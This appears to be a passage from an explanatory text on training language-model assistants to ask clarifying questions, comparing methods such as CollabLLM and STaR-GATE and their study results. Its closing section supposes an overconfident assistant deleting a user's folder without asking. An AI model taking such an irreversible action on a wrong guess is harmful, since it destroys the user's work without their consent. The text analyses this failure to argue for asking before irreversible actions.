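Without special training, language models rarely ask for clarification. In a test reported in *CollabLLM*, GPT-4o asked on 15 per cent of ambiguous questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 16 per cent. Both are old models, and newer ones reason at length before they reply, which might help them notice ambiguity more often.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the opposite. With ReAct, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications above low reasoning effort, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The researchers concluded that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer to the question as they had understood it. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely asked in any condition and almost never did when it expected corrections. None of these are the largest models available, so the trend may not hold for those.

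Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did well without asking. When someone asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. Its direct answers beat all the interactive methods in this test, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. Like archiving the folder, such an answer is a compromise that serves several goals fairly well. It is a sensible alternative to asking when the user can skip what they don't need, but this approach doesn't work for irreversible actions because the assistant cannot carry out several versions of them.

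### Training models to ask

REVOIR makes its calculations during the conversation, which takes many language model calls per turn. Training could teach a model to ask good questions without those calls. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) was among the first attempts to do this with simulated users. The main training methods differ in what they reward and whether they penalize asking a question.

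| Method | What training rewards | Cost of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Andukuri and colleagues | The probability of an ideal response, given the conversation | None, but at most three turns |
| *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* | Reaching the answer each user expected | A direct answer wins ties |
| *CollabLLM* | Success at the task, plus a judge's rating of engagement | A penalty for the length of the conversation |
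| *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* | The share of withheld details that the assistant recovers | None, but a limited number of questions |

In Andukuri and colleagues' method, GPT-4 reads a simulated user's profile and writes an ideal response to a request. The model being trained cannot see the profile. It holds ten conversations with the user and is trained on the one that makes the ideal response most probable. Because nothing penalized questions, the model could lose the ability to answer and only ask more questions, so they also trained it on its own final responses. After two rounds, its responses beat the original model's on 72 per cent of tasks. In the household test described above, however, the same method satisfied only 34 per cent of preferences, no more than a model without this training.

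Letting direct answers win ties gives asking the smallest possible penalty, so asking is better if it helps even one more user. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* reports that a Llama 2 model trained this way asked 56 per cent of the time. Its decisions matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for asking at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising when its own direct answer would do, at 61.9 per cent compared with 55.4 per cent for random choices. Clarifying an ambiguous question is worthwhile only if the model can use the reply. A separate model trained to detect ambiguity matched the human labels more often but produced slightly worse answers.

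*CollabLLM* is the only one of the four methods that explicitly penalises asking, which it does through a length penalty. Both this penalty and the engagement rating can reach 1, so a question that the judge finds engaging can offset its own penalty without improving the result. After training, the model asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, compared with GPT-4o's 15 per cent, but also on 28 per cent of clear ones, compared with 4 per cent. If every mistake counts equally, the trained model makes better decisions about when to ask than GPT-4o only when more than about 38 per cent of users' questions are ambiguous.

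In a study with 201 participants who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent. Writing a document leaves many details open, so questions are more likely to help there than in factual lookups.

### Rewarding what the answers recover

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* starts with a detailed description of a photograph. A language model splits it into details, withholds up to 15 of them and rewrites the rest as a short request. The assistant asks a simulated user one question for each missing detail, though it doesn't know how many there are, and then writes a full description. Its reward is the share of withheld details that appear in its description.

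Rewarding only the final result credits a whole series of questions. In the folder example, asking about space gains 1.7. Half the time, the assistant then asks about tidying and gains another 4, which adds 2 on average. Together the questions gain 3.7, the full value of knowing the goal. Training can therefore reward a first question that helps only because of the second.

With patient simulated users, training raised the share of details the assistant recovered from 28 to 78 per cent. When the assistants could not ask questions, the trained one recovered 14 per cent and the untrained one 15, so the improvement came from the questions. The researchers also trained an assistant with impatient users, who might stop answering at any point. With a limit of three questions, 19 per cent of these users answer only one, 35 per cent answer two, and 46 per cent answer all three. This should have taught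 the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first. But when tested with impatient users, the assistant trained with them recovered 66 per cent of the details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69 per cent.

The researchers then tested the patient-trained assistant with 76 people, who tried to recreate a photograph by describing it and answering questions for as long as they liked.

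| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got better images in less time when the assistant asked fewer but longer questions. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn from simulated users what to ask real ones. It is much weaker evidence about when to ask, because both assistants kept asking until the person stopped them. In simulations where the assistant could choose when to stop, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

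### Is asking an alternative to inferring the goal?

Asking can be treated as one more action, which an assistant with a reward based on uncertain goals will choose when it is the best one. Clarification can also be seen as an alternative to goal inference, since an assistant that can ask may seem not to need a belief about goals or a reward built on that belief.

The folder table supports the second view. If asking which goal the person has reduces the reward by 2, asking yields 8 under every goal, while the archive has an expected value of 6.3. The largest regret from asking is 2, compared with 5 for the archive. An expected-value assistant and a worst-case assistant would therefore both ask, without any special rule about questions.

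But some of the rewards described earlier do not favour asking. Hindsight optimisation never rewards a question, as the earlier example with waiting showed. Action matching rewards the assistant for doing what someone who knew the goal would do, and that person would not ask about it. A question therefore always gets zero when training scores each action separately, although the assistant can give up a point by asking in order to be right later if training adds up the scores over the conversation. Developers who train a model to copy experts who already know the user's goal should therefore expect it not to ask.

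The idea of a rivalry is more convincing as a point about what the assistant needs to know, because it can ask "What would you like me to do with it?" without a list of goals, a probability for each or a table of payoffs. A calculation based on a list can also underrate such a question. Suppose the designer left the handover off the list, and the assistant thinks the person wants either space or a tidy folder. It then values "Space or tidying?" and the open question equally, although only the open one invites the person to mention a colleague. Dong and colleagues restrict their assistant to questions with fixed answers to keep the calculation manageable, so they give up this advantage.

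Even so, an assistant without any belief about the user's goals can't decide well when to stop asking. Inferring those goals lets an assistant skip most questions. The household assistant that always asked needed 22 questions to do about as well as REVOIR did with two.

### Bad questions and bad guesses

Some questions are pointless because the assistant already has the answer. Grand and colleagues found that 18.5 per cent of Llama-4-Scout's questions in Battleship, and 14.6 per cent of GPT-4o's, could reveal nothing new. Calculating the information gain before asking eliminated nearly all of them. Users of the trained model in *CollabLLM* complained that it asked them to repeat things they had already said. A penalty per question discourages such questions, but only if it is on the same scale as the payoffs. If a designer multiplies every payoff in the folder table by ten and leaves the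 penalty at 2, the assistant will ask about differences that were previously too small to justify a question.

The person cannot answer some questions. If they say "I don't know" with probability $u$, whatever their goal, a full answer in the folder example is worth $3.7(1-u)$ instead of 3.7. If asking lowers the reward by 2, the assistant should act without asking when $u$ is above 0.46. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with simulated users who brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still gave the best answers of any method when its answer was final.

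Training with simulated users can hide this problem, because the simulator usually has all the relevant information. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* gave its simulator the expected answer to each factual question. The researchers discarded replies that gave the answer away, but clarification helped even with questions that had only one meaning, which suggests that some of the remaining replies contained hints. A real user who needs to look up a fact can't give such hints. The photograph study had a milder form of this limitation, since participants could look at the picture while they answered, whereas people who are still making up their minds have nothing comparable to look at.

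The most harmful failure is to act confidently on a wrong guess. As in the off-switch game, the assistant's own calculation gives little protection when its belief is wrong. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the person wants space, when the evidence supports only 50 per cent. It calculates that deleting the folder is worth 9.7 and that a full answer would add only 0.3. If asking carries a penalty of 0.5, it deletes the folder without asking. Given the evidence, deleting is actually worth −5 and asking is worth 9.5. A designer who doubts the assistant's confidence can require it to ask before any irreversible action, whatever value it calculates. In this example, the rule lowers the expected reward by 0.2 if the assistant's 99 per cent estimate is right, and raises it by 14.5 if the correct figure is 50 per cent.
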